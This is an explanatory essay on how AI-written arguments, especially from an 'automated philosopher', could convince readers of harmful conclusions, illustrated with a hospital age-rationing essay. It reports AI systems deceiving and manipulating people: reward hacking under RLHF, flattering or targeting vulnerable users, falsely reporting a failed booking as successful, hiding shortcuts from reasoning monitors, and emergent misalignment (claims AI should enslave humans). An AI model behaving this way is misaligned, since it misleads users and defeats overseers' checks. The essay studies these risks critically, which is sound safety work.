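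Before RLHF, the reading model's bad arguments were often easy to spot, because they cited irrelevant evidence or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with subtler fallacies and with selective quotations and invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. RLHF also made the programs harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and the evaluator could easily find the mistake.

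Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

### What a later check changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model writing the arguments was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the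 model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question was.

The researchers then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training on ratings raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

This seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces misleading arguments, at least for reading questions. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In another run with the newer model, they cut the passages again. Accuracy was barely better than guessing, but they reported no reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, although this is close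 to what worried Wen and colleagues.

The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

Withholding the passage from raters in a reading test is a mistake that a competent developer would fix. Other subjects have no equivalent text to give raters. For example, no document settles whether a hospital should ration care by age, and even philosophers rating essays on the question would have to judge the arguments largely on their own merits. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about subjects like this than about those where a rater could look up the answer.

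### When ratings train accuracy

A further comparison by Wen and colleagues helps to separate the two cases. They trained the programming model again, but rewarded a program only if it passed all the tests for its problem, not just the two simplest. Correctness improved, and the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, which may have inflated the original result. But that flaw presumably affected both training runs, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them. More likely, the full set of tests caught errors that the two simplest missed.

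On the reading task, rewarding only correct answers also raised accuracy, but the model's explanations remained poor because nothing in training rewarded them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This is a problem for training an automated philosopher, because explanations are all it produces. To get explanations that are both sound and convincing, someone who can find the errors in them has to rate them.

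Whether a rater can check an answer depends partly on time. In the reading task, groups of three to five people produced the correct answers without a time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It also depends on the kind of claim. A rater with a hospital database can check a survival rate in an essay about patients over 80, but not the premise that a year of life is worth less at 85 than at 40. If raters check only the figures, training should make the figures more accurate, but the premises will still shift towards what the raters find appealing.

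### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They write that this has already happened in production systems, but they attribute it to users' feedback, which they distinguish from paid evaluators' feedback. Developers get huge numbers of user ratings for free, but a user who has just asked about their own plan or belief is poorly placed to rate the answer impartially.

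In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, because the update had made it too flattering to be reliable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the updated model endorsed grandiose claims, telling one user who seemed to claim to be God that they were "stepping into something very big".

Flattery can also affect moral advice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues that models endorse either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presents. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on 2026 research by Cheng and colleagues, warn that flattery can harm psychologically vulnerable people by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. A doctor who already favours an age limit might get an automated philosopher's endorsement and mistake it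 for independent support.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how much training on users' approval could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers updated the model on this feedback and collected new conversations.

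Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or commit theft, the model began to encourage them. When they revealed a political opinion, it agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was. In both cases the model could earn the reward with a single reply. In another setting, the model told users that their booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. That model was not output-only, but it still deceived users only through text, which they couldn't check.

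Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most of the simulated users give sensible feedback and only a small minority approve of harmful advice. The background information on that minority included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling, because an auditor who read 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

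The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers designed the feedback to reward harmful advice. The hints about vulnerable users may also have been easier to pick up than any in a real conversation. The results show that a model can learn to target people if some users reward harmful advice and the text they send identifies them, but not how often this happens in commercial products. An automated philosopher that publishes the same essay for everyone can't single out readers in this way, although training could still favour essays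 that exploit the most common weaknesses.

### When a log stops being a record

A log seems less exposed to these pressures, because it isn't meant to please or convince anyone. For example, a system might monitor a hospital's ventilators and write a line whenever it detects a fault. If engineers use the log only to repair ventilators, their reactions never reach the system, and the log is a record of what it detected. But suppose the engineers find 40 warnings a night tiresome and retrain the system to produce fewer. It could then raise fewer false alarms, or it could stop reporting some real faults. The engineers can tell which has happened if they inspect the ventilator after every warning and also check some that produced none. If they only count the warnings, they are training the system to write a log they like, and they can't tell whether it leaves out real faults.

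Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it as a record of how the model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally penalised this reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Because shortcuts still raise its score on the task, training favours taking them without mentioning them.

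Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the LessWrong user Vincent Cheng in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives the detailed figures. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

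If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a similar run where the process that assigned rewards did not have access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

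Keeping a model's written reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is accurate. Williams and colleagues did not train their models on written reasoning, but when they gave the models a private space to reason in after training, the reasoning still leaned heavily towards justifying whatever behaviour had earned approval. Developers can also favour incomplete reasoning without using it in any reward. If they train five versions of a model and release the one whose reasoning shows the fewest problems, they may have picked the version that leaves the most out.

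## How an automated philosopher arrives at convincing arguments for harmful conclusions

Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. Readers who can't find anything wrong with an argument may take it to be sound, but they can miss a false premise that seems obviously true or a claim whose meaning changes between steps. The essay about patients over 80 has both faults, and a system could write it even if nobody had asked for that conclusion.

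### The hospital essay, step by step

Without its examples and anecdotes, the essay's argument might run like this:

1. The hospital has too few beds and staff to treat everyone who would benefit.
2. A hospital that can't treat everyone should use its beds where they do the most good.
3. The good a treatment does depends on the years of life it adds, and a year at 85 is worth less than a year at 40 because people's health is worse by then.
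4. Patients over 80 gain fewer years for each day in a hospital bed than younger patients do.
5. Doctors under pressure can't weigh every case fairly, so they need a simple rule.
6. Age is the only simple rule that everyone can apply in the same way.

Therefore, the hospital should stop treating patients over 80.

The conclusion seems to follow from the premises: the shortage means the hospital must choose, the beds should go to the patients who gain most, older patients gain least, and the rule must be simple, so it can't allow exceptions. A tired administrator might well agree with each premise.

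However, the claim that patients over 80 gain fewer years is plausible only as an average. The conclusion covers every patient over 80, so the argument works only if the claim is true of all of them. Suppose an 83-year-old with a broken hip would spend 5 days in hospital and gain 4 years of life, while a 60-year-old with a complicated illness would spend 40 days there and gain 10 years. The older patient gains 0.8 years per day in hospital and the younger one 0.25. Even if a year after 80 counts for only half as much, the older patient's figure is 0.4, which is still higher.

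The essay's call for a simple rule is meant to fill this gap, but doctors already estimate how much a patient would benefit before they operate, and the essay gives no reason to think that age is a better guide.

The assumption that beds are scarce has a similar problem. It may be true on a crowded night in January, but the conclusion applies all year, even when beds are free and turning away an 85-year-old helps nobody.

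The premise about the value of a year is harder to test because it is a moral claim, which hospital records can't settle. Readers can still check what it implies in other cases. For example, it also implies that a 30-year-old whose disability shortens their life expectancy should wait behind a healthy 30-year-old with the same injury. A committee that finds this unacceptable has a reason to doubt the premise, even if no member can say what should replace it.

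A weaker argument still holds after these corrections. When two patients need the same bed, doctors may give some weight to how much each would gain. Many people would accept that, which helps explain why the essay convinces them. The average and the rule may be a thousand words apart, and each paragraph seems reasonable when read alone.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose a reader checks an argument's premises one at a time and is 95% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the probability that six premises are all true is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. It falls to 60% for ten premises and 36% for twenty. A reader who accepts twenty premises this way and then treats the conclusion as established has overlooked a 64% chance that at least one premise is false.

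Real premises are seldom independent. Without assuming independence, the probability that ten premises, each 95% likely to be true, are all true can be anywhere from 50% (if no two can be false at once) to 95% (if they are either all true or all false). For twenty such premises, the range is 0% to 95%.

These figures measure how much support the argument provides. If an argument is valid and its premises have a 60% chance of all being true, the conclusion is at least 60% likely. It may be more likely, because it can be true even if a premise is false.

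The arithmetic also explains why a long argument can be more convincing than it should be. Few readers would treat a claim as settled if they thought it was 60% likely. But if a skilled writer breaks the claim into ten steps, each 95% likely, readers may accept every step and then the conclusion, even though it is still only about 60% likely.

### What happens when readers' approval decides

An automated philosopher can write far more arguments than anyone will read, so a person or program has to choose among them. During training, developers may reward arguments that raters like. Later, an operator may generate several drafts and publish the best.

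Suppose a system writes 10,000 arguments for startling conclusions and 1% of them are sound. The share is low because most startling conclusions are false, and an argument for a false conclusion can't be sound. If readers accept 80% of the sound arguments and 5% of the unsound ones, they accept 80 sound arguments and 495 unsound ones. About 14% of the arguments they accept are therefore sound.

Now suppose the system's writing improves until readers accept 40% of the unsound arguments. They still accept 80 sound arguments, but they also accept 3,960 unsound ones, so the chance that an argument they accept is sound falls to 2%. Their approval has become weaker evidence of soundness because they are now only twice as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one, down from 16 times as likely.

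The damage depends heavily on how many of the arguments were sound to begin with:

| Share of arguments that are sound | Chance that an accepted argument is sound, if readers accept 5% of unsound ones | The same chance, if readers accept 40% of unsound ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2% |
| 10% | 64% | 18% |
| 50% | 94% | 67% |

Better writing does limited harm when the conclusion is ordinary, but it makes readers' approval almost worthless as evidence when the conclusion is startling. These numbers are invented, though a disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues found a change in the same direction.

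This kind of selection doesn't require training. An administrator who wants an age limit could ask a system for fifty essays, show them to a few colleagues and circulate the one none of them could fault.

This doesn't require bad intentions either. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible, considers an AI that is friendly and far more persuasive than any person, but mistaken about ethics. The obvious way for its developer to make it better at philosophy is to have it write arguments and ask professional philosophers to rate them. But philosophers can reward only what sounds right to them, so this trains the system to persuade them, whether or not its arguments are correct. The post warns that such a system could set humanity permanently on the wrong path.

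One suggested remedy is to penalise the system whenever people approve of something provably wrong, though the person who suggested it doubts that it would work. One difficulty is that few mistakes in ethics are provable, so the penalty might make the system careful in mathematics without changing its essays on age limits.

### Why philosophy is hard to check

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long worried about this. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he reasons that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions correctly, and that people find these questions very hard. At first he could think of only three ways for AI to go well in this respect. People could solve the important problems in advance and program in the answers. They could learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand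 mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Or an AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people.

Others later suggested two more ways. Humanity could halt technological progress and spend thousands or millions of years thinking, perhaps with help from AI. Or AI systems could remain open to correction by their users, enough of whom would care about getting philosophy right. Dai thinks human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating make it likely that something would go wrong in each case. He accepts that humanity has a significant chance of getting lucky, because a fairly good future may not need so much philosophy.

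In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. In mathematics, a proof can end a debate, perhaps after a couple of rounds of finding and fixing flaws, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In philosophy, people answer arguments with counterarguments, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. Dai compares this to a machine that can revise its answer any number of times. The machine may eventually reach the right answer and keep it, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is final. By this standard, the doctors' failure to find a mistake in one morning did not show that the argument was sound.

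Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, judging them, and letting past arguments change how one proposes and judges. Developers may be tempted to train a model to imitate only the judging, then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thinks this has some chance of turning out well, but he sees no way to be confident that it would avoid disaster. RLHF works in much the same way, with a reward model rating the outputs.

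Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in discussing the argument with Dai. He expected that an AI open to correction could help its overseers with hard philosophical questions, and would take care not to corrupt their values if they told it they worried about this. Dai replied that in a fast-moving world such an AI might have to ask people many questions, which could themselves corrupt the people who answered. Shah pointed out that the same questions could corrupt people who thought of them unaided. That is true, but a system that can ask thousands of questions will come across more of a person's weak points than the person would alone.

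### How good AI systems are at philosophy

There are few careful measurements of AI's philosophical ability. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below PhD students and professional philosophers but above most undergraduates. This is one writer's impression, and because models improve quickly, it is safer to treat it as a minimum for the systems of late 2026.

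That level may already be enough to persuade people at the hospital. Most doctors and administrators have studied less philosophy than an undergraduate majoring in it, so an essay whose flaws a doctoral student would notice might still convince them.

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to improve further, partly because philosophy needs few experiments and partly because evolution gave humans some philosophical ability without selecting for it directly. The post gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build an AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. If so, an automated philosopher could do a lot of good, but its readers would still need a way to tell its good arguments from its merely convincing ones. The post describes two plans for this.

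In one plan, described in a post published by the research organisation Forethought, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. A reader who commented on the post saw no reason to believe this. If the assumption is false, the human graders will reward some arguments that only sound right, and each generation of AI graders will learn from the one before to do the same.

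Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking whether different systems reach the same answers. Agreement would be good evidence if the systems reached their views independently, but weaker evidence if they learned from the same graders. When a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a similar check, Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

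The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. Developers would then put philosophical questions to whichever system did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematical problems. But reasoning that works on checkable questions may not work in philosophy. A system could forecast the hospital's admissions perfectly and still be unable to judge how much a year of life is worth at 85. One commenter proposed also checking whether the system's basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That seems sensible, but deciding whether they are plausible is also a philosophical question.

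### A fictional case

Jessica Taylor's short story "Moral Reality Check" follows Janet and Derek, two employees of a fictional AI company. Derek has found concepts inside the company's language model that seem to represent reason and morality, and he has made a version of the model that gives those concepts more weight. This version is an output-only system because it runs on a server with no internet connection and Janet questions it by typing.

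The model calmly writes that morality means acting on principles that every agent could follow at once. Humans constantly break their own laws and act inconsistently, it continues, so a truly moral AI could limit their power without needing to kill them. They might die out because AI systems outcompeted them for jobs and bought up the land. When Janet objects that this would amount to murder, the model replies that ethicists disagree. On a libertarian view, it writes, a woman with spare food who doesn't share it has not murdered the people who starve.

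Janet finds the reasoning good, and it frightens her. She considers shutting the system off but isn't sure that would be right. Yet the model's answer about murder has a gap much like the one in the hospital essay. Letting people starve could be terribly wrong even if it isn't murder, so disputing the word doesn't show that the outcome is acceptable.

Janet and Derek then train another version to criticise the first. It objects that a principle everyone could follow may still serve horrible aims, and that a concept inside a model may not match morality even if someone has labelled it "morality". Janet is relieved, but she notices that the objections don't form a coherent moral theory and wonders whether the critic is biased.

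The story believably shows how an intelligent reader can be swayed by one fluent text and then reassured by the next, with no way to judge either. It is not evidence that a real system would behave like the one in the story.

### When narrow training spreads

Real models have produced harmful philosophical statements that nobody asked for or rewarded. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

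Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the version of the study published in *Nature*, describes the main experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. They then asked it about other subjects. One request, which *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reprints, begins "Tell me 3 philosophical thoughts you have" and asks for a focus on humans and AIs. Some of the model's answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a specific set of questions unrelated to coding, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model.

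Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain mentions rates of up to half of the cases analysed. The rate clearly depends a great deal on the model and the questions.

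When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a control model trained on secure code. They also scored each answer for alignment on a scale up to 100. On the philosophy question, the insecure-code model averaged 74.7 and the control averaged 87.9. The gap was wider when they asked what the model would wish for (65.9 versus 98.0) or what it would do as ruler of the world (66.8 versus 96.7).

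Only two of the 12 open models tested showed the effect consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Affected models had usually learned most of the coding task before the misaligned answers appeared, so developers could often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models significantly more misaligned, and stopping early enough to prevent this always sacrificed more than a tenth of the task performance. The test questions partly concerned safety and harm, so they overlapped with the medical examples. Still, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on poor clinical advice should worry more than a software company that fine-tunes one on some bad code.

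*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is fragile and depends on minor features of the training data. Models at first seemed to recover after seeing a few good examples, but this was largely because of differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. The researchers also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Across all 13 datasets, the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.079 and 0.001, while Ministral-3-14B averaged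 0.565.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that developers have solved the problem. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 on deception. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because its unusual architecture kept the training method from reaching much of the network. The largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tested only one closed model, GPT-4o, so it is unclear how far any of these results apply to the strongest closed models.

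Standard tests can miss the problem too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when asked to answer in a format that resembled the coding tasks, a model trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

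An automated philosopher could pass a standard ethics test and still write something monstrous, but only on topics that resemble the bad examples in its training data.

These experiments measured whether answers were harmful, not whether they were convincing, and a bare statement that AI should enslave humans would convince few readers. But if a developer then trained such a model on readers' ratings, the crude statements would probably disappear first, because raters dislike them. Any harmful conclusions that remained would be those with arguments good enough for raters to accept.

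### Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion

Readers can reject a valid argument for a monstrous conclusion without finding the mistake, because at least one premise is probably false. Suppose a doctor is 99% sure that the hospital shouldn't turn away everyone over 80, then reads a valid argument with six premises that it should. The premises can have at most a 1% chance of all being true, so the doctor's doubts about them must add up to at least 99 percentage points, or an average of at least 16.5 points each. If the doctor is 95% sure of every premise, those beliefs are inconsistent, and the doctor has to become less confident either in the premises or in the view that the policy is wrong.

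With twenty premises, the doctor may be able to keep believing each premise and still reject the conclusion. A 5% doubt about each premise adds up to 100%, so a reader can be 95% sure of each one and 99% sure that the conclusion is false, provided the premises are hardly ever false at the same time. A long argument is therefore easier to reject than a short one when the reader doesn't know which step is wrong.

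Rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems false protects readers only if the conclusion really is false, and people have been confidently wrong about that before. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a case against punishing sex between men, which he never published. Most of his contemporaries would have taken the conclusion as proof that he had made a mistake somewhere. Defenders of slavery could have dismissed the arguments for abolition in the same way.

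A filter that blocks outrageous conclusions would block some correct ones. In the calculation with 10,000 arguments, it would remove 80 sound arguments that readers would otherwise have accepted, along with 495 unsound ones, or 3,960 unsound ones once the system wrote more persuasively. The case for a filter therefore grows stronger as the system becomes more persuasive. It is strongest for text that recommends withholding something people need to survive, because deaths from a mistaken policy are irreversible and people can still make the blocked argument themselves.

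Building the filter into the system's training may have another drawback. According to *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence*, training an AI to be more aligned with people can suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning, since good reasoning might lead it away from what people want. For example, it might adopt the view that no moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes, because that view fits best with serving human wishes. Users who then asked it about the nature of morality would get an answer that training had favoured because it was convenient.

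Philosophers have also long published arguments for shocking conclusions, mostly with little effect. In 1987, Daniel Callahan argued for limiting publicly funded life-extending care by age. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, still has no upper age limit. In 2006, David Benatar argued that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity died out, but people have continued to have children.

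This record is reassuring about arguments in books and journals, because few officials read them and other philosophers soon reply. But the hospital's system produces a new essay every night for the people who decide who gets a bed, and nobody is assigned to reply.

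## How far AI-written text moves the people who read it

Most of the large effects that researchers have measured come from conversations, in which a chatbot can answer each objection as the other person raises it. An observed-only system can't do this, because it produces static messages that people read once and can't answer. The danger from the hospital's nightly essays therefore depends on how much of a chatbot's influence comes from the text itself rather than the exchange.

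### One message against one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the two directly in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect as the gap in average final rating between these people and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

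Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation with a model. A message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and one written by GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved it 2.94 and 3.60 points further. (The paper gives these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.) A short message, which the reader cannot reply to, therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

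The comparison also changed two things at once. A nine-minute conversation lets the model respond to a person's particular doubts, and it contains far more text than a 200-word message. A longer essay could make up some of the difference if people mainly respond to the amount of information, but not if they mainly respond to having their own objections answered.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study conducted in Hebrew with 200 people, found significant changes of opinion regardless of the mode of interaction. But a study of that size could easily miss a difference of 3 points, so it doesn't seriously challenge the larger result.

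### What makes a model persuasive

The same experiments tested several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| Sending whichever of 12 or more draft replies a reward model rated most persuasive (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
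| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The small effect of personal information suggests that an essay written for everyone is almost as persuasive as one tailored to each reader, although many people have feared tailored messages most.

Generating many drafts and keeping the most convincing can make AI-written text more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose among drafts. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

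Models were more persuasive when told to provide information than when told to use psychological techniques. Those told to provide information moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw people out about their own experiences as some canvassers do, worked worse than telling them only to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion.

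Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when they told it to use information. They estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at first, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

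The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced slightly more falsehoods but wasn't significantly more persuasive. So if a fact-checker removed a text-only AI system's false claims, the system could still be about as persuasive, provided it had enough true ones to replace them.

### Written arguments on their own

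*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This means that AI persuaded people about as well as humans did, not that it had no effect.

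Seven of the 12 estimates come from static messages, all shorter than 500 words. Five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the other two used GPT-4, so the pooled evidence on one-way text describes models several generations old. The results varied a lot between studies. The model, format and subject together seemed to explain most of the variation, but none was significant alone. Twelve estimates are too few to separate their effects reliably.

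Two tests of GPT-4o, described in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), suggest that AI can write better arguments than most people. Both were based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI had the model write similar arguments and asked contractors to rate them. Their ratings put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted the model's replies on the forum itself, where its accounts reached the 98th percentile for how often they changed people's minds.

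The secret accounts also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so their success partly reflects manipulation. The forum's users had also asked to have their minds changed, which few readers do. Linch still considers the test more realistic than most, because someone using AI to do harm would lie too.

Readers may be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI rather than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI, because they thought it was less open to persuasion. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, so those who argued less were easier to persuade. Presenting itself as an AI gave no advantage when the researchers sent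 a one-way message that people could not answer.

This fits the meta-analysis, which found AI and human text roughly equally persuasive, but it doesn't show that people resist one-way text. When readers can't reply to either a human or an AI author, they may argue back less with both.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. The 6,923 people being persuaded were not told whether their partner was human. The first three of the four experiments covered UK policy and again measured agreement from 0 to 100. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

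| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | Another eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
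| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To find out why the AI was winning, the researchers held it to a similar length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12.

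The AI's main advantage over experts might largely disappear in essays, because a human essayist has no strict time limit. The AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in an ordinary conversation. A person with a week to spare could fit 37 claims into an essay of that length, though the AI could still write one every night.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The hospital's doctors know more about medicine than these participants knew about policy, but they may be no better at spotting false claims outside their own specialty.

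In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence. Linch objects that people may decide differently when more than a few pence is at stake. The result is still evidence that text can change what people do as well as what they report.

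Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

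### Differences between models

Models also differ in how much they persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In August 2025, a conversation with one of four models raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8). A video of up to a minute of a human advocate arguing for the same policy raised support by 13.5 points.

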